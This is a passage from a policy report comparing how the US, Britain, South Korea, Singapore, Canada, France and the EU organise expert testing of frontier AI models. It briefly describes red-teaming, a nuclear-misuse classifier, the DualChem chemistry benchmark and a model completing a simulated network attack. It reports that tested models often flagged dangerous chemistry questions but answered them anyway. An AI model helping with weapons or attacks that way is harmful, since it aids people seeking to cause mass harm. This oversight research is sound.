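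The government can still act against a model by other means, but CAISI has had little say when it does. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But nobody in the government is legally required to consider CAISI's evaluations, and Transformer found that they apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

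Transformer also noted that the developers' safety reports on these models listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI institute and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that CAISI's tests were less useful, but CAISI may have reported problems that the companies or the government preferred to keep private.

### Ten laboratories on a taskforce

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in experts from the rest of the government. CAISI still chairs it. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 people from more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

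The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories into the taskforce. The department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Idaho, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia also work for the NRC.

The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. Its members are supposed to develop new tests, assess risks together and take part in red-teaming, in which experts try to get a model to do something harmful. When the two departments announced the taskforce, they did not divide these subjects among the laboratories or commit any laboratory to a specific number of staff-years.

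Pacific Northwest chose two representatives for the taskforce: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before their release and help determine whether people could use them for harm (PNNL, 2024). Two representatives can put CAISI in touch with a laboratory's specialists, but they can't do much testing themselves.

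The NRC can count on the laboratories' time more than CAISI can, because the NRC pays for specified work. TRAINS members are to "lend" their expertise, equipment and resources. If a laboratory's own sponsor needs the same specialists, CAISI probably has to wait. With a budget of $15 million, though, CAISI could hardly afford to hire ten laboratories on the NRC's terms, and it would struggle to build the same range of knowledge itself.

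The laboratories also test AI without CAISI. The Energy Department is developing adversarial tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for cyberattacks on the power grid. It is also building testbeds where developers can safely try new AI systems, and it assesses how well models do scientific work, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Only part of the laboratories' AI evaluation work should therefore count as support for CAISI.

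### A nuclear test with secret answers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In 2024 it began working with Anthropic to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

Anthropic could not have done this test alone. Much of how nuclear weapons work is secret, so the company's staff might not know whether a strange answer from Claude was nonsense or an accurate design detail. The government's experts would know, but they could not explain it to people without clearance. Anthropic therefore supplied the model, and government specialists questioned it in a classified setting and judged the answers. They could share only conclusions that did not reveal secrets.

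In August 2025, Anthropic announced a more practical result: a classifier, built with NNSA and the national laboratories, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It is meant to flag a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how reactors work. NNSA supplied indicators of dangerous requests. Anthropic used them to write artificial conversations for testing, so it did not have to give the government its users' real ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests, and began using it on Claude's traffic.

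Anthropic published the 96 percent accuracy figure and the general method, but not the classified questions or how well Claude had answered them, so outsiders can't check how dangerous the model was to begin with. The figure may also be too optimistic for real use, because people who want a weapon have good reason to disguise their questions.

In a reactor review, the operator presents the whole safety case. Here, a complete safety case would have required both the developer's knowledge of the model and the government's knowledge of the danger. NNSA had no license to grant or refuse. Anthropic decided what to do with the results, and the arrangement did not need CAISI.

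### Partners outside the government

CAISI also works with companies and nonprofits under cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal agency and an outside partner do research together. The agency can contribute staff and equipment, but under US law it cannot pay the partner. This suits an office with little money, but the partner needs some reason other than payment to take part.

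In March 2026 CAISI signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for analyzing data its owner doesn't want to hand over. A developer may not want to give the government its model, and the government may not want to show the developer its secret test questions. Software could run the questions on the model and release only the score. CAISI and OpenMined plan to study methods of this kind, using tools that include OpenMined's PySyft, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). If these methods work, a laboratory could test a model without either side sharing its secrets with the other. Someone would still need to check that the model tested was the one the developer later released.

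The agreement signed in February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, has produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale published in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. CAISI and other government experts advised on the scope and the categories of questions, and Scale built the test.

Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions cover subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. None is an open request for a weapon, but each could come from a student with a failed experiment or from someone who wants to make a poison, because both would use the same procedure. The test measures whether a model can answer correctly, whether it detects the possible misuse, and whether it answers anyway.

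Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. They answered about 50 percent correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent, as Sehwag reported in *Introducing DualChem* (2026). Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who answered about 32 percent correctly on their own and about 48 percent with help from a model. This improvement over what people can do alone is called the model's uplift.

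The models often identified questions as potentially dangerous but usually answered them anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' danger ratings also agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

These results are easier to interpret for ability than for safety. The rise from 32 to 48 percent shows that models can help trained chemists with written questions, but not whether the chemists could then make anything in a laboratory, where equipment and practice also matter. On safety, answering an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask it probably have a legitimate reason. It is more troubling that the models' judgment of the danger had so little to do with how they responded.

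Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions itself. He also hoped the company could build more such tests in any field the government cares about.

Scale has an obvious interest in that, because it sells services to both government and industry, and Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought almost half of it in 2025. CAISI therefore needs enough chemists of its own to judge whether a test is good or merely convenient. Speed is another weakness. DualChem appeared 20 months after the agreement, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period. A test can remain useful for newer models, but only if it doesn't become too easy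 for them.

CAISI is working on general guidance for measuring uplift. It asked for public comments on a draft in November 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guidance could make it easier to compare the work of laboratories and companies, even when CAISI has no part in the tests.

### A classified process for cyber capabilities

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the lead in assessing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified set of tests. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

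The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. The agencies had to consult NIST's director on the tests, but the order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA consults about a particular model, and it does not mention CAISI.

A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the early access is meant to give the partners time to strengthen their defenses before the model spreads. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

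There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It knows far more about cyberattacks than a small Commerce Department office can, and a realistic test may depend on unfixed software flaws. Publishing such a test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may want to use a dangerous ability as well as warn people about it. Outside researchers can't check a classified test for mistakes or see whether the NSA sets the threshold for technical or political reasons.

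The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised more practical problems. Important developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short. The order also provided no new money and did not make clear who should do some of the technical work. In a related memorandum three days later, Trump told the Defense and Energy departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. This could include joint testing, so the national laboratories may get more AI work that bypasses CAISI.

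A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline and began discussing next steps with others (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The administration apparently did not publish the text, so outsiders can't tell how the NSA will use CAISI's cyber team, which already runs similar tests.

### The halt to public reports

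A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing its results within the government. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's account.

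Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House's science adviser to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of it as possible. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe ones (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

CAISI still published some work. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and NIST's news list has later items on another Chinese model (GLM-5.3), on a joint exercise with the British institute, and on how to respond to incidents during AI training. The halt therefore seems to have applied mainly to reports on American models. If so, the public can learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models from a government tester, but has to rely mostly on developers or testers abroad for information about the American models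 that more Americans use.

In November two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI still formally reports to NIST's director. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Defenders thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. CAISI had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6, and its staff may well do more good if someone in the White House reads their work. But closeness did not help Japan's support organization before Fukushima, when it depended on the ministry that would have had to act on its warnings.

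An informal arrangement also makes responsibility hard to trace. If CAISI's leaders drop a finding after a phone call, there may be no written instruction for Congress to ask about. France tried to reduce this risk by requiring its merged regulator to publish the results of its expert assessments. CAISI has no such duty, and the administration has already shown that it can stop the reports.

Public reports would be especially useful now, because companies are largely supervising themselves. In September, Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were doing it.

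### Laboratories that work with the companies they test

The national laboratories also use AI models and develop new ones with AI companies. The largest program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. That December, the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations for the program. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the same companies whose models CAISI tests by agreement.

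Individual laboratories had closer ties to AI developers before that. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and Anthropic announced that Livermore would offer Claude to about 10,000 employees. Both laboratories belong to TRAINS. The Energy Department also plans to have private developers build AI data centers on its land.

NIST has also joined the Genesis Mission, through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST (2026)). CAISI is not one of these centers, but NIST's director is responsible for both them and CAISI, and has also been CAISI's acting director.

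These ties could bias a test. A laboratory that has built a research program around a company's model would find it inconvenient to report that the model is dangerous, and its managers may also want to keep early access to the company's next model. The Energy Department has a larger stake, because a serious warning about one of its partners could embarrass a program that the president regards as a national priority.

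Government testers could also be biased against a company. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. A harsh government report on an Anthropic model would now raise suspicion that the testers were trying to please their superiors.

There is still a good case for the ties. A physicist who uses a model every day probably knows more about what it can do than one who sees it only for a short test. The laboratories are also customers of the AI companies, so unlike a consultant who earns a living from the company under review, they have good reason to look for faults in the products they depend on. For nuclear weapons, there is no independent group of experts to turn to instead. The IAEA's standards for nuclear regulators allow for this situation, as long as the regulator watches for bias in the advice.

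The safeguards are weaker than in the NRC's case because the NRC's disclosure law does not cover tests for CAISI. CAISI could ask each laboratory on TRAINS to list its agreements with AI developers, and have a laboratory without ties to a particular company check the most important results. It would have ten laboratories and several other agencies to choose from for most chemistry or cyber tests, but very few for nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department oversees all of those.

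## Britain and the AI institutes housed in universities and research laboratories

CAISI borrows many of its experts, but the British government hired its own AI testers. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France instead gave the work to existing research bodies. None of these institutes can itself stop a company from releasing a model.

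### Staff, budget and computing

DSIT, the science and technology ministry to which the AI Security Institute (AISI) then belonged, reported in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, who had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI gave its funding as £66 million a year.

In July 2026 Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding claim is right, since AISI's £66 million was about $88 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. The gap would be wider without the loan money in CAISI's figure. The staff claim is harder to check, because AISI's figure covers only technical staff and NIST gives no headcount for CAISI. The claim would be consistent with CAISI having about 30 people, which is plausible on its budget. But CAISI can also ask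 ten national laboratories for help, so comparing only the two offices' own staff exaggerates the difference in expertise.

AISI's budget is due to grow. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute but did not specify how many years it would cover.

Although AISI is built around its own staff, salaries probably take up a smaller share of its £66 million than one might expect. If 100 technical employees all earned the top advertised salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of the total. The rest has to cover policy and support staff, computing, grants and any outside contracts. AISI's list of its resources includes more than £15 million in grants for outside research but no figure for contractors, so it is unclear how much testing it buys.

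The institute also relies on shared computers. It has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, and to a planned larger machine. The £1.5 billion that AISI quotes for this computing is the value of the whole program, which other researchers also use.

### Hiring on special terms

AISI was competing with AI companies for staff. In 2024 it took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Departments normally have to hire through open competition but may make exceptions. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* says the institute made some short-term appointments because the civil service lacked the necessary skills.

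The AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays more than the normal scale. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offered between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary salary and a "technical allowance". At the top of the range the allowance was £70,395, nearly half the total. Companies still pay more, so the institute also advertises early access to unreleased models, freedom from commercial pressure and opportunities to publish. The successful candidate needed a security clearance, which normally requires five years' residence in Britain and so excludes many foreign specialists.

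These terms made quick hiring possible, but they are less good at keeping people. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment for 24 months, a short time to build a testing program and train a successor. The leadership has changed as well. AISI's website listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but in October he gave evidence to members of parliament as co-founder of another organization, Resolution. The witness list for that hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), also shows that Henry de Zoete had replaced AISI's interim director.

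Several of AISI's senior staff used to work for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests. That experience helps them know what to look for, but it also means they may be judging the work of former colleagues. The same concern arose in Germany, where federal officials had to judge the work of support organizations they had come from.

### Two evaluations with outside partners

AISI worked with researchers from British and American universities on a study of political persuasion, which *Science* published in 2025. In three experiments, almost 77,000 people talked with AI models about political issues, and the researchers measured how much the participants' opinions changed. The team compared 19 models, including some it had trained specifically to persuade, on 707 issues. It also checked the accuracy of more than 460,000 claims the models made.

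Special training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. The most persuasive models gave answers full of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. The participants had agreed to discuss politics, whereas people who come across a chatbot in daily life may stop reading.

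University researchers could take part in this study because it required neither secret information nor access to an unreleased model. Tests of hacking ability often require one or the other, which makes the developer the essential partner. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) described such a test, for which OpenAI gave AISI its latest model before release. AISI had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-stage task that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 stages in two of ten attempts.

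The model succeeded in two of ten attempts, which shows that it could carry out a long attack without help. Ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed, and a real company might notice the attack and respond.

### Early access and its limits

AISI has access agreements with the main developers but no legal right to see their models. In September 2026 the White House asked the American companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The companies restored access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A foreign government's request had kept AISI from doing part of its work despite its good testers and large budget, and more staff would not have helped.

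In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, reports of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to access and of a power to stop a release. A law granting these powers could be hard to enforce because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain could forbid them to sell an untested model to British customers, but a company might then release it only elsewhere.

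The government had earlier been reluctant to turn AISI into a regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would give the institute binding powers, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. This approach allows a data protection authority to deal with a company that misuses personal data, but it is poorly suited to a model that could help thousands of people attack computer networks.

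In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave a reason for having experts inside the state (Narayan, 2026). Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws against child labor in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament therefore created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for expertise, but unlike the inspectors, AISI has no law to enforce.

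### An adviser close to the prime minister

AISI's influence comes mainly from its position in government. After Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, his government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that setting up a new department would take 12 months, as long as three generations of frontier models. AISI kept working through the move, which came less than three years after it opened.

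The move brought AISI's staff closer to the person who can act on their advice. On 29 November 2026 they wrote to Burnham about AI companies that use AI to build their next models. They considered the outcome highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read from the letter to members of parliament the next day and published it. He also proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies, according to the transcript posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

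CAISI has had no comparable success in public. But a warning that suits the prime minister's plans is an easy case, and Burnham had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. A finding that embarrassed the government or a company it was courting would be a harder one. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, are to give a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the gift gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

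AISI has been able to publish a good deal so far. In 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, a report on whether such systems will become harder to oversee, and results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Institutes in several other countries use Inspect, which gives them outside support that headcounts don't include.

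### South Korea: 42 evaluations, none before release

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded research laboratory, so its evaluators are research staff and not officials of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is in charge of AI policy. When the institute launched in November 2024, the government planned a team of about 30.

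South Korea's parliament gave the institute a legal basis afterward, through the AI Basic Act, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. The act requires the minister to establish, designate or operate a safety institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A future minister could therefore probably move the work to another body, but could not easily abandon it. Britain's AISI has no such legal protection.

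By August 2026 the Korean institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, more than DSIT reported for AISI. The numbers are a poor comparison because a quick run of standard questions and a month of attempted cyberattacks would each count as one evaluation. The Korean institute tested none of the models before release. Money Today reported that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit unreleased models, and the ministry did not say whether it would create one.

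The first published result, in December 2025, was for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. It scored higher on several safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of those models came out in 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Kakao's model performed against its current competitors. The result also suited the ministry, which promotes the Korean AI industry.

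The ministry told Money Today that hardly any other government published evaluations of commercial models. It counted only two from Britain, both joint projects with the United States, and none from Singapore, Canada or France. The British figure is too low, given AISI's report on Mythos Preview, so the ministry's other counts may also be unreliable.

Unlike Britain, South Korea has a ministry with legal powers over AI companies. It can inspect them, order them to correct violations, and fine those that refuse. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) notes that the ministry plans to wait at least a year before imposing fines. The institute's findings could eventually support the ministry's orders, much as KINS supports the Korean nuclear regulator's decisions. So far, though, the institute sees a model only when the public does, and by then an order may come too late.

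### Singapore, Canada and France: institutes made from existing bodies

In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The center already did publicly funded research on trustworthy technology, and the government wanted it to bring together the country's researchers and provide scientific advice for AI policy. The university employs the center's researchers, and their advice goes mainly to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecommunications and media and writes much of Singapore's voluntary guidance on AI.

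In 2025 Singapore and Japan led a joint test with other countries' institutes, including those of Canada, France and South Korea. The partners translated questions into ten languages and put them to two models with published weights, and local speakers checked the answers. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and automatic grading still needed human review. A small institute can contribute usefully to this kind of testing, because a tester in London or Washington may not notice a dangerous answer in Malay or Telugu. Because the weights were published, the partners also didn't need a developer's permission to run the test.

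Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about a tenth of AISI's budget per year. A small office in the industry ministry coordinates the work, which is divided between two organizations. CIFAR, a research charity that already ran much of Canada's national AI strategy, funds projects by university researchers, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on the government's own priorities. The government wanted to use the country's strong academic research in AI. Most of the academics keep their university jobs, so a headcount of the institute would miss them. They also choose their own topics within the program, and CIFAR can't simply order them to test a new model at short notice.

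A Canadian bill to regulate AI had lapsed by January 2025, shortly after the institute's launch. The institute therefore had no AI regulator to support and began as an adviser to ministers.

France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, in January 2025. It is a network of four bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government office that analyzes digital platforms. Each body employs its own experts. The prime minister's secretariat for national security and a directorate of the economy ministry steer the network. The government wanted to coordinate existing expertise without setting up a new legal body.

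That same month, France merged its nuclear experts into their regulator, arguing that a single organization would work faster, but it left its AI experts where they were. The two choices are fairly easy to reconcile, because France had no AI regulator that could have absorbed the experts, and the four bodies have other work to do.

### A government employer or a research host

| Country | Who employs the evaluators | Who can use the findings |
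|---|---|---|
| Britain | the central government | the prime minister, other ministers and existing regulators |
| South Korea | ETRI, a public research laboratory | the science ministry, which can order corrections |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | the media and telecommunications regulator |
| Canada | universities, the National Research Council and a small government office | the industry minister |
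| France | four existing public bodies | the prime minister's office and the economy ministry |

An AI institute is easier to start inside a university or research laboratory. It has laboratories, an administration and colleagues from the first day, and academics can contribute without giving up their careers. Britain, by contrast, had to negotiate exceptions to its hiring and pay rules for AISI. But AISI's managers can move their staff to an urgent test, whereas a network has to ask several employers, each with its own priorities.

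A university or laboratory host should also give an institute more continuity. ETRI and Nanyang Technological University will probably outlast any minister's plans for AI, and researchers there can move to other projects if the money runs out. But this protects the researchers' jobs more than the government's access to their expertise. A Canadian professor whose grant ends after three years may well keep working on AI without testing anything for the government.

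Early access seems to depend more on agreements with developers than on who employs the testers. South Korea had no such agreements, even for models made by Korean companies, which its government could presumably have asked. A university might find agreements harder to get, because developers worry about leaks and its staff may lack security clearances. AISI has a secure workplace and colleagues from the intelligence services, and developers benefit from its testing because it has found dozens of weaknesses that they could then fix.

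Academics are normally freer than officials to publish without a minister's approval, but this freedom helps them less when a company owns the evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A professor who had signed the same access agreement would face the same limits. The joint language test avoided these limits by using models that anyone could download, but the models that most worry governments are usually not available that way.

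## The European Union: outside experts written into the AI Act

American and British testers need a developer's consent to access an AI model, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access and fine a company that refuses. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market, called providers. These models can do many kinds of tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

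The EU is the AI case closest to the nuclear pattern, because one body has legal powers over the companies and the law itself provides for outside technical help. But a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, whereas a reactor needs a license before it starts. The AI Office also has no permanent institute like IRSN, which supported the French nuclear regulator. The Act provides for a panel of individual experts, one or more testing centers, and experts whom the Commission may appoint to evaluate a particular model.

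### Powers in force since August 2026

The rules for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

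The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce risks. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

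The amendments also added to the AI Office's work by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the office is to receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". It therefore still has to compete for money every year.

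### Sixty experts appointed as individuals

Article 68 requires the Commission to set up a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission chooses the members for their up-to-date knowledge of AI, and each must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for 60 people to serve in a personal capacity. The members began their two-year terms in June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers took effect, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

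The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models. It can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The office decides whether an alert leads to an evaluation. The panel can therefore raise dangers the office has not asked about, an ability the IAEA wants nuclear support organizations to have.

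The Commission pays panel members fees for their work. National authorities can also ask them for help, and since the 2026 amendments those authorities' governments may have to pay at the same rate. Panel members must be impartial and keep what they learn confidential.

The IAEA's definition of a technical support organization excludes groups of individual consultants. The panel has no laboratory or engineers of its own, and most members presumably have other jobs. Sixty good advisers can tell the AI Office that a test is badly designed, but they can't easily spend three months running a better one.

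### Testing centers and the Joint Research Centre

The testing centers come closer to a technical support organization, at least as the law describes them. Article 84, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These centers are to perform the tasks that an earlier EU law gives to product-testing facilities. They are also to provide independent technical or scientific advice when asked by the Commission, national authorities or the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The European Commission's *Article 84* page gives the full text.

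The article lets the Commission choose the centers and does not specify who pays. It also does not define a conflict of interest, so a university laboratory that receives free computing from an AI company might or might not qualify. The Commission does not seem to have designated any center by early December 2026, more than two years after the Act became law. National institutes such as France's INESIA could be candidates.

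The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, would be another source of technical support. It began as a nuclear research center. It belongs to the same institution as the AI Office but has its own management and works for many other departments. In October 2025 it published six studies by outside researchers on how to identify and classify general-purpose models and assess their computing power, abilities and risks (European Commission (2025)). This work has direct legal consequences, because the Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk.

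The JRC therefore helps the AI Office decide what to measure, but there is little sign that it does much testing of frontier models itself. It relied on outsiders even for the six studies. Its staff have no commercial reason to please an AI developer, but they work for an institution that also wants a strong European AI industry.

### Who may test a model for the Commission

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks or, if the documents it has demanded are not enough, to check whether the provider is following the rules. It must first consult the AI Board. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may also start with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its own tests and safeguards.

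The Commission can leave the evaluation to the AI Office's staff or appoint independent experts to do it. It adopted the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), less than two weeks before its powers began. Under these rules, it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose other experts after a public call, or buy the work through ordinary procurement. It can also keep a standing list of approved experts, which would save time in an emergency.

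The regulation could give these experts much better access than most outside testers get. The Commission can demand the model's source code and weights, access to the computers it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, argued in its comments on the draft that access affects both how rigorous an evaluation is and how far others can trust it.

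The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the test, so that the company can't read the questions.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission checks whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The NRC normally asks American laboratories about the past five years, so the European rule is more lenient. Neither rule excludes everyone with a past contract, but under the Act an expert who fails the independence test cannot do the work. The Commission must also consider earlier evaluations the expert did for it, but the regulation does not specify whether that experience counts for or against the expert.

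A provider can object to an expert, but the objection can end the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This standard should discourage companies from challenging every evaluator who might be critical.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets a fee, but the Commission presumably pays the experts, since they work on its behalf. No levy on AI companies covers the cost, whereas a levy did cover IRSN's reviews of French reactors. The 2026 amendments do make providers pay for testing certain high-risk AI systems that need an outside test before sale. An approved body tests the system for the Commission, and the provider pays that body directly.

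The experts' work ends with the evaluation, and the Commission decides what action to take. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases it can act much faster. If the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market while it investigates.

### A tender worth 9 million euros

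The AI Office had begun looking for outside help a year before it could enforce anything. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with a deadline of 25 August. The contracts were worth 9.08 million euros according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, while the European Commission's 10 July notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), estimated 9.33 million. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the money would come from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

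The AI Office divided the work into six lots. Five covered particular risks:

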